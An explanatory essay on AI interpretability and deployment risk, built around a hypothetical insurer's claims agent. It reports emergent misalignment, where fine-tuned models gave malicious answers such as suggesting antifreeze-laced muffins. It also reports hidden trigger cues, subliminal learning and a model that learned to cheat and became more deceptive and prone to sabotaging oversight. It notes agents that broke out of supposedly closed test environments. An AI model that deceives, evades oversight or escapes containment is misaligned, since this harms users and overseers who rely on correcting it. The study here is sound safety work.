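*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

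The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a request contains ten incriminating tokens that score 8 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 3.5, and the probe flags it. If the attacker pastes the request into 990 tokens of harmless code, the average is −0.91, and the probe lets it through. Using the highest token score instead would catch the request, but one misleading token in a very long prompt could cause a false alarm. As a compromise, DeepMind's researchers took a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and used the highest of these averages.

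| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues combined the results of nine such tests into one error score, in which flagging a harmless prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. The chosen probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. These figures support the claim in the paper's main text that probes perform comparably to language models, but not the claim in one caption that they perform better. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini. Using the probe for clear cases and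 Gemini for the uncertain 8% produced fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini.

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage system to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every conversation as Claude writes and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system requires about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system, which had no probe.

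It is less certain that the new system is harder to defeat. Anthropic paid people to try to break it, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Testers of an earlier version without a probe had found 13 in 695,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

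A stronger argument for the probe is that it makes different mistakes from a language-model classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with such a classifier's scores than two of these classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the larger classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Two copies of the same model are poor checks on each other, so a low-compute check with partly independent errors is valuable.

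Anthropic also says that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. DeepMind's results are a reason for caution about that claim, because the probe it chose missed twice as many of the disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The two companies tested different probes on different subjects, so both could be right about their own systems.

A probe that detected wrongful refusals would help the insurer more than one that detected weapons questions, but it would be much harder to train, because the insurer knows of so few examples.

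### Detecting a mistake without being able to correct it

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could use a model's internal activity to correct its mistakes. They gave small language models 400 patient descriptions or messages from patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. Yet a probe trained on the model's internal activity distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

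The real gap is probably much smaller. An AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, while 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The researchers also scored the answers by keyword search, and refining the search raised the share to 72.9%.

The mix of cases may also have inflated the probe's AUROC. A doctor invented 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages, and only 12 of those contained hazards. A probe that had learned only to distinguish invented cases from real ones would therefore have an AUROC of about 83%. Some of the probe's apparent ability to detect medical hazards could come from detecting differences in writing style.

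Basu and colleagues' attempts to correct the models are more informative. They tried several ways of changing the internal activity of Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named concepts that people can turn up or down.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
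| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: turn up features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push activity towards that of detected hazards, at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

For Steerling, switching hazard concepts off worked better than any other adjustment to them, but switching off random concepts corrected even more mistakes. Without that control, someone might have thought the researchers had found the cause of 17 errors.

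The features in the third row came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to represent a model's activity as a combination of recurring patterns. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but turning up the top 20 changed nothing. They suggest that later layers compensated. But they trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens and accept that a better one might work.

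The method in the last row did best but still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The counts also omit the 256 harmless cases, where pushing the model towards detecting hazards could have caused false alarms.

Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe instead to flag likely errors for a person to review. The AI company could do the same for the claims agent, holding any flagged refusal until an employee has checked the photograph.

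### When simpler methods work better

Anyone who proposes looking inside a model should compare the results with those of the best method that doesn't use its internals. The AI company's probe for unreadable photographs, for example, might do no better than ordinary software that measures blur. The probe would be worth having if it caught photographs that look clear to people but that the model failed to interpret.

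Methods based on sparse autoencoders have often done badly in such comparisons. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind gave this work lower priority in March 2025, after the autoencoders' features proved worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. These results favour one way of examining a model's internals over another, so they don't count against examining internals in general.

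Konrad and colleagues cite research in which prompting and fine-tuning controlled models better than sparse autoencoders did. Barez and colleagues report that giving automated auditing programs tools for reading a model's internals brought no clear benefit over experiments on the model's inputs and outputs.

*Steering vectors*, which push a model's activity in a chosen direction (as in the last row of the table), are more promising. But Barez and colleagues note that a vector that works on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. To stop its agent from giving in to pushy claimants, the insurer should probably try changing the instructions first, which it can do without the AI company's help.

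### A model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer. These steps give another partial view of the process, in ordinary language, and a deployer can sometimes read them without access to the weights. The steps can affect the answer, because the model generates each new token from the text so far, but they don't necessarily mention everything that affected the answer.

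Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Chen and others at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers in their written reasoning. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thought the answer was C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed the hint's influence in most cases. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

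Written reasoning can also leave out changes that a probe detects. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which probes found a strong internal signal for refusing a request. The signal dropped sharply partway through the reasoning.

Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore more informative than reasoning that doesn't. If the agent writes "the claimant sounds foreign, so this may be fraud", the insurer should investigate immediately. If it writes only about the policy wording, the claimant's English may still have affected the decision. The insurer can test this by correcting the grammar in some refused claims without changing the facts, then resubmitting them. If the decisions change more often than when the same claims are resubmitted unaltered, the written reasons were incomplete.

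Developers can also accidentally make written reasoning less useful. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning shows that it broke a rule, the model may learn to leave this out of its reasoning and still break the rule.

### False confidence

An incomplete explanation can do harm if people treat it as complete. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception, and announces that there isn't one. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 1% chance of such a mechanism, equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and was certain to recognise it if they examined it. Finding nothing should then lower their estimate only to about 0.7%. In practice, the team wouldn't know what percentage they had covered or how reliably they would recognise deception.

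Barez and colleagues want researchers to say what they examined and which tools they used. "We found no deception mechanism in the most influential 10% of connections" is a much weaker claim than "the model has no deception mechanism", but one that evidence could support.

A convincing label is another source of false confidence. AI Frontiers describes a study of BERT in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. The pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. If an insurer's dashboard showed an active feature labeled "suspected fraud", staff might well accept the model's refusal of a claim, since explanations can make people more willing to follow wrong advice. But the feature might respond to something other than fraud, or have no effect on the decision.

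Even careful explanations of very small networks, far simpler than the claims agent, have needed correction. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers explained in 2023 how some networks learned to perform a type of abstract algebra. Others argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

Tools can also stop working without anyone noticing. A steering vector that has lost its effect doesn't produce an error message, and neither does a probe that has started to miss things after an update. The AI company would need to keep testing its probe on labelled claims, much as the insurer has to keep testing the agent.

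### The dispute over interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into understanding models' internals. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on the subject in an April 2025 essay and hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

AI Frontiers argues against trying to understand AI models by tracing individual neurons and circuits. Models may be too complex to explain this way, just as the weather is too complex to predict by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind would have to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. AI Frontiers also cites the poor results so far. In one DeepMind project, researchers spent months finding the parts of a large model involved in one task, but those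 parts explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

A model's size is a persuasive reason to doubt that we can have a complete explanation of it that a person could understand, but a much weaker reason to doubt that partial views can help, because a probe only has to detect one property.

AI Frontiers supports some of these partial views. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons and using them to detect and change a model's behaviour, which is roughly what probes and steering vectors do. So the success of probes in 2026 doesn't refute AI Frontiers' criticism of mechanistic interpretability, especially since Barez and colleagues don't count a probe as mechanistic unless researchers also test for causation. But Basu's results suggest that this preferred alternative may work less well than AI Frontiers suggests, because the method that did best was of this kind and still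 failed to correct most of the errors.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Gemini paper, holds a view between those of Amodei and AI Frontiers. He doubts that interpretability will reliably show whether a very capable model is deceptive, and treats it as one of several imperfect defences. He favours methods that are useful now, even if they leave most of the model unexplained.

Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested" and see interpretability as one layer of protection among several. They still expect it to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, but accept that better training might eventually reduce the need for it.

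They also recommend that anyone planning a large investment in interpretability first estimate how much safety it would add, compared with other uses of the money. The AI company and the insurer could make this estimate for the claims agent with a six-month trial. They could send employees 2,000 refusals chosen by a probe and 2,000 chosen by a program that uses only the claim and the agent's answer, without telling them which were which. If the employees found 20 wrongful refusals in the first group and 19 in the second, the probe would have added very little.

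## Which gaps in understanding are hazardous?

Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. But some parts of the gap can remain for years without causing harm, and some serious accidents would have happened even if it had been closed.

A *hazardous gap* is something people don't understand about a system that could lead to serious harm before anyone notices and corrects it. Four questions help to pick out such gaps:

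1. Can the unknown factor change while the system is in use?
2. Would a failure show in time for someone to act?
3. Can people undo the harm?
4. Would many copies of the system fail together?

If the unknown factor can't change, the system will probably go on performing as it did in tests. If it can change, the other three answers indicate how much damage a new fault would do. A rough estimate of that damage is the number of wrong decisions per day, multiplied by the days until someone stops them, the share that nobody can put right, and the number of organisations with the same fault.

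Suppose a new fault makes the claims agent wrongly refuse 2% of claims, or 11 a day, and the insurer notices after 120 days. By then the agent will have wrongly refused 1,320 families. If a late payment can't repair the damage in one case in ten, 132 families will suffer lasting harm, or 528 if three other insurers of the same size rent the same model. If all four insurers had noticed within a week, the total would have been about 31.

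### A gap that does little harm

Nobody can fully explain how a large commercial model adds up a column of figures, but ordinary software can check its total. Suppose the agent totals a repair estimate with £1,240 for tiles, £365 for labour and £95 for waste removal. The software adds the same figures and holds the payment if the totals differ.

An update could change how the model adds in every copy at once. This hardly matters, because the software would catch a wrong total before any money moved, but the gap in understanding would become dangerous if someone removed that check to save time.

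The check also misses errors in reading the estimate. If the agent misreads the labour charge as £865, the software will add the wrong figures and approve £2,200, which is £500 too much. Not knowing how the model reads an estimate is therefore a separate gap, and the insurer needs another check for it.

### What good performance depends on

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. Their AUROC on one set of patients was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors.

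Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping more of them alive.

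The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but decided not to try the networks on real patients because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it by hand.

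Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each factor and for a few pairs of factors. It also learned the asthma pattern, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 AUROC on this dataset, so a hospital would have lost almost no accuracy by choosing the readable model.

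Alex John London, who defends the use of opaque medical AI, argues that a model that rates asthma patients as low-risk is correct about what it was trained to predict, which is who will die *given usual care*. It could help doctors find patients who need more than usual care. He thinks the mistake is using it for a decision that its data can't support, so he would limit each model to decisions it has been tested on.

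*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) largely agrees. The original researchers wanted to know how likely patients were to survive at home, but had data only on patients in hospital. They openly assumed that low-risk patients would have similar chances in both places. The paper credits the readable model with exposing the problem, but criticises the researchers for changing the weights that looked odd instead of concluding that the model answered the wrong question.

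London is right about the mistake, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die if sent home. A test on thousands of past patients would confirm the 5%, because they all received intensive care. The 25% would show up only in a trial that sent asthma patients home. To avoid such a trial, someone has to question the pattern beforehand, which is much easier with a readable model.

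Correcting weights by hand is limited too, because it fixes only the patterns that look strange to a doctor. If good hospital care made some other condition look half as dangerous as it was, the risk curve for that condition would still slope the expected way, and probably nobody would question it.

The insurer could have the same problem. Suppose it used to send a surveyor to check every subsidence claim, and people with weak claims withdrew them when they heard about the visit. Nearly all the subsidence claims in its records would be valid, so an agent that paid almost every one would do very well in a test on those records. If the insurer then stopped sending surveyors because the agent was performing so well, the weak claims would return and the agent would pay them.

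### How a change will spread

People who change an AI system usually know what they want the change to do, but may not know what else it will do. Jan Betley and other researchers discovered the best-known example by accident in early 2025, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One said that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, a model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

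GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. This suggested that the models were responding to what the security flaws implied about whoever wrote the code, and not just to the flaws.

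A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. A developer who tested the change on it first to save money could easily have concluded that the change was safe.

Specialists didn't expect this either. After the results came out, some people on social media called them obvious. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, replied that his team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, and none of this was what they had expected. *on emergent misalignment* quotes the exchange. Because the survey was taken beforehand, it is much better evidence than people saying later that they would have predicted the results.

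Later studies have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found increases on all six of its tests, the largest of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. In a wider set of openly available models, those that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in four model families, including the newer Qwen3.5. However, other researchers found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the results were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A company will find it harder to predict whether its next update will cause an irregular effect like this than a uniform one, because a harmless result with one model or dataset is weak evidence about the next.

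A partial explanation came about four months after the discovery. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then turned these features up in the original model to see which made it misbehave, and ten stood out. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

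Their explanation fits the persona account of AI assistants. Among the characters a model can imitate, an unpleasant one is more likely to write insecure code, so training on insecure code strengthens that character. Such a character is also hostile to humans and gives harmful advice to unhappy spouses, so the training affects the model's answers to questions unrelated to code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By turning up single features, they got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind rely on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

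The toxic persona feature might also give an early warning. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and which questions brought it out, and the fine-tuning was brief. A company that doesn't know what to look for would have to recognise the right feature among thousands of others that had changed.

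### Repairs that may only hide the problem

Wang and colleagues also found that misaligned models seemed easy to repair, since further training on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers. *An Emergent Mirage*, a later paper, makes this less reassuring. Models in its experiments also recovered very quickly at first, but this was largely a side effect of the length of the responses in the training data.

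In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying problem in models they had trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models looked normal on the standard questions but could still give malicious answers when part of the prompt resembled the code training.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start gave similar results. For the mixtures with code in the table below, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. In the recipes, the fish dishes all contained poison and the rest were harmless. The last row gives the result for one question, in which the user is bored on a road trip or a fishing trip.

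| Model and bad share of its training data | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% |

Nobody planted these triggers on purpose, unlike the year 2024 in the experiment with secure and insecure code. They also show that the original study's reassuring result about insecure code requested for teaching purposes was incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned when the test prompts included cues from the training prompts.

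Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. They still think repairs can be worthwhile, since the repairs often remove misbehaviour in ordinary situations and make it less common elsewhere. But a developer who sees no misbehaviour on the standard questions can't tell whether the repair has removed it or confined it to particular prompts.

Suppose the AI company fine-tunes the claims agent on 6,000 of the insurer's old letters, and 300 of them gave claimants a false reason for a refusal. Those 300 are 5% of the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment in models trained on data with as little as 5% insecure code. The agent might do well on ordinary test claims but behave badly on those that resemble the 300 letters. This is far from certain. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text that people had written naturally,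 they found broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. Still, it would take the insurer little effort to run some of its tests in the same format as the training letters after every change.

Reading the training data may not be enough to foresee a change in a model's behaviour either. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they named *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

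Cloud and colleagues reliably found this effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and they and others have found it in some small open models. According to the 2026 paper, the effect comes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers might avoid the effect by training differently. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

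A fondness for cats is harmless, but a harmful bias could spread in the same way, because companies often train new models on text from older ones. If an old version of the claims agent were biased against tenants, a new version trained on its summaries of repair estimates might inherit the bias, even if the summaries never mentioned who owned the house and an employee who read them all found nothing to remove.

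### What the system can reach

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers from test environments that staff had wrongly believed were closed. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. Explaining why an agent tries to get out requires understanding the model, but a properly closed environment would contain the agent whatever the explanation.

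*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that risk management starts by setting out a system's purpose, operating conditions and boundaries. This is harder for general-purpose AI than for most products, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it, and which other systems use its output. The paper adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

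The insurer's agent may be able to change the bank details on a file, even though the insurer never gave it permission to and believes it can't. Suppose the agent can send messages to other departments, and one of those messages goes to a program that updates customer records whenever a request comes from inside the company. The agent can then change bank details by sending that program a request. Ten connected programs, including the agent, have 90 possible one-way links between them, and a check of the agent's own permissions covers only the nine that start from the agent.

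An ordinary program uses only the links its programmer wrote into it, so unused links do little harm. An agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so it can try any link it finds and could expose a mistake that had been in the insurer's network for years.

This gap can also defeat safeguards that don't depend on understanding the model. The £1 million daily limit works only if every payment goes through the software that counts payments. If the agent can also send money through the refunds department's software, the limit doesn't cover those payments.

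The insurer can look for such routes by having someone use the agent's account to try to open an outside website, change a bank account and pay a refund. They should repeat these attempts whenever anyone connects a new tool. Failed attempts don't prove that no route exists, for much the same reason that clean tests don't prove a model has no hidden objective. But trying takes little effort and doesn't require access to the weights.

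### How components and agents interact

Even people who fully understand each part of a system can be surprised by what the parts do together. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers had listed new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on how flies develop, for about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. He watched the prices for several days and worked out that each seller's program was setting its price based on the other's.

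Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that this second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy it from the first seller if anybody ordered it. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.268, so both prices rose by almost 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $50 passes $23 million in 55 days. The higher price reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed, and then dropped to about $106.

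Each program did a single multiplication, and anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result in a minute. The sellers presumably knew only their own. Luckily, nobody bought the book, but even a complete account of how one program worked would not have been enough to predict the result.

AI models make such interactions harder to foresee because they don't follow explicit rules whose combined effect anyone can calculate. The interacting parts can also belong to the same company, as OpenAI found when its GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

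Suppose the insurer tells its agent to accept any estimate for a common roof repair that is up to 10% above last month's average, and repair firms start using software that finds the highest quote likely to succeed. The average could then rise by 10% a month, and after a year the same repair would cost about 3.1 times as much. If these repairs originally made up a tenth of the insurer's payments, the total would rise by only about 21%, far too little to reach the daily limit. Someone reviewing the claims one at a time would find that every decision followed the rule.

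The insurer could break this loop by comparing quotes with a price list that doesn't depend on what it has recently paid. The insurer should also test the agent with the other programs it will deal with, and watch totals over months as well as individual decisions. It can't test everything, because the repair firms can change their software without telling anyone.

### Whether a signal still tracks what it stands for

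People usually monitor a signal that stands for what they care about, such as the light at Three Mile Island that operators took to mean a valve was closed. If the signal doesn't match the actual condition, they may feel safe when the danger is greatest.

During training, AI developers rely heavily on one such signal, the score from a reward model, and adjust the main model to raise it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a leading reward model to favour the harmful answer in 1,000 pairs from a single subject area also reversed its preferences in seven other areas. The same data produced a less complete reversal in the language model from which the reward model had been built.

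In the experiment, narrow training on preferences pushed the reward model's internal representations of good and harmful answers closer together, whatever the training data contained. Only harmful data also moved the harmful answers to the side that gets a high score. Even harmless narrow training might therefore leave a reward model with less room to tell good answers from bad, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test in use.

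This was a deliberate experiment, and a reversal in all seven areas would probably be obvious to anyone who read a few of the highest-scoring answers. A reversal in one rare area would be much harder to notice. If a developer used the reward model to train the claims agent, the scores would keep rising as the agent got worse in that area, so anyone who looked only at the scores would think the training was going well.

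A test score can also fail to reflect what it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues trained a model on coding problems in a way that led it to cheat. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active than before. A developer would have needed signals other than the main test to see a reason to investigate.

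The insurer's signals can fail for much simpler reasons. Suppose it uses phone calls from refused claimants to predict how many appeals will succeed. Someone rewrites the refusal letters to be more polite, and calls fall from 60 to 30 per 1,000 refusals. This would look like an improvement even if wrongful refusals had doubled. To find out before the appeals are decided, staff could reassess 200 recently refused claims from scratch, without seeing the agent's decision.

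### Comparing the gaps

The answers in the table are editorial judgements, not findings from the studies. They assume that people use the system for important decisions and have only ordinary safeguards. "Surroundings" means everything outside the model's computation, including its data, its permissions, and the people and programs it interacts with.

| What people don't know | Can it change in use? | Would failure show in time? | Can people undo the harm? | Would many copies fail together? | Where the gap lies |
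|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model does checked arithmetic | Yes, with an update | Yes, at once | Yes, since nobody has been paid | Yes, but the check catches them all | Mechanism |
| What good performance depends on | Yes, and using the system may change it | Often not | Not if a patient dies | Yes, wherever the same conditions change | Mostly surroundings |
| How a change will spread | Yes, with every update | Perhaps not, if a rare cue triggers it | The model can be restored, but not always the people it harmed | Yes | Mechanism |
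| What the system can reach | Yes, when anyone connects a tool | Often not | Often not, once data or money has left | Sometimes, if organisations share a set-up | Surroundings |
| How components and agents interact | Yes, without notice | Slowly, and mainly in totals | Usually, if only money is involved | Yes, if many follow the same rule | Mostly surroundings |
| Whether a signal still tracks what it stands for | Yes | No, because the warning itself has failed | Depends on what the signal protects | Yes, if they share the signal | Either |

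Whether a gap lies in the mechanism is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, but a better one to who can close it. Nobody can explain the model's arithmetic, for example, and that does no harm here. The insurer can trace what its agent can reach, find out how its old records were produced and watch repair prices without the AI company's help. It can't work out how an update will spread through the model, and the AI company can do so only in part, so the insurer has to compensate by testing after each change and rolling it out slowly.

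A failed signal deserves attention first because it makes the other gaps worse. The insurer can tolerate not knowing how an update will spread if successful appeals would soon reveal a problem. But if it has misread what the appeals mean, it lacks that protection and probably won't know it.

The same gap can also be dangerous in one use and harmless in another. A hospital that used the pneumonia model to send patients home would have put people with asthma at risk. If it had used the model only to choose patients for extra attention, and given everyone else the usual care, people with asthma would still have gone to intensive care. The doctors would have understood the model no better, but that gap would have been much less likely to cause a death.

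## How should people decide whether to run, limit or withdraw a system?

A hospital could have used the pneumonia model safely for one purpose and dangerously for another. It therefore makes more sense to approve or reject a particular use of an AI system than the model itself. People still have to decide what evidence to require before approving a use and what would make them withdraw approval.

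### Licensing AI like a surgeon

Konrad and colleagues think outside checks should determine whether an organisation may use an AI system. They use the term *open-box fallacy* for the view that the developer must first explain the model's internals. They say such explanations are useful because they can reveal faults that tests miss. But a fully explained model could still be a bad choice if nobody monitors it or the people it harms can't appeal, and an unexplained one may be acceptable if people can check what it produces.

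The main comparison is with surgeons. Nobody has a theory of what happens in a surgeon's brain when she decides where to cut. Before she may operate alone, she has to pass examinations and work under supervision. Examiners may ask her how a disease works, but not how her neurons produce her judgements. Once she operates alone, others monitor her results, injured patients can sue her, and the authorities can withdraw her licence.

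The comparison with surgeons has some weaknesses. An examination is informative about a surgeon partly because someone who can do a hard operation can usually do a similar, easier one. This is often false of language models. A bad surgeon harms only her own patients, while a fault in a popular model can harm people in many organisations in the same week. A surgeon can also lose her career, whereas withdrawing a model's licence punishes only the company behind it, so the company has to be accountable for the model's mistakes.

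Konrad and colleagues accept part of this, since they compare the institutions around surgeons with those around AI and don't suggest treating AI as a human expert. The differences between AI and human experts are also better reasons for narrow licences and slow rollouts than for demanding an explanation of the internals. A hospital that knew how a model worked would still need to limit how many patients one fault could affect.

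### Six requirements, and the weakest one decides

Konrad and colleagues want every important use of AI to have six properties, each addressing a different problem. The last column applies them to the claims agent.

| Property | Problem it addresses | What the insurer has |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a stated use | A model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one | A £5,000 limit, but no list of permitted claim types |
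| Independent checks | A company's evidence about its own system may be incomplete or biased | Staff who can settle a claim unaided, but no outside reviewer |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | Random reviews of 2% of completed claims |
| Accountability | Someone has to answer for harm | The insurer answers for the agent's decisions |
| A way to appeal | The people affected notice errors that evaluators miss | Appeals that take about four months |
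| Withdrawal | New evidence should change whether the system may run | A pause button, but no rule for when to use it |

Each property scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The result is the lowest score. If the insurer scored 1 on everything except withdrawal, its average would be 83%, but its result would be 0, and the insurer couldn't use the agent until it had written rules for stopping it. Konrad and colleagues reject averages because a good score for monitoring doesn't help a family that has no way to appeal. A score of 1 on all six properties only allows the authorities to consider approval.

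This rule would be very strict in practice. Konrad and colleagues rated AI safeguards in five areas as high, medium or low on each property, and every area had at least one low rating. New York City, for example, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to notify applicants, but a rejected applicant has no meaningful way to challenge the tool's decision. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but outsiders usually can't see whether a lender's model is getting worse. These ratings are illustrative and don't measure how any particular company behaves.

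The rule could block useful medical devices. Of 692 AI medical devices in the review mentioned earlier, only 62 had a planned study of how the device performed after release. Konrad and colleagues say that the lack of such a plan would block approval, so the rule could have stopped up to 630 devices, some of which have probably helped patients. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a device for a limited period while its maker sets up the study.

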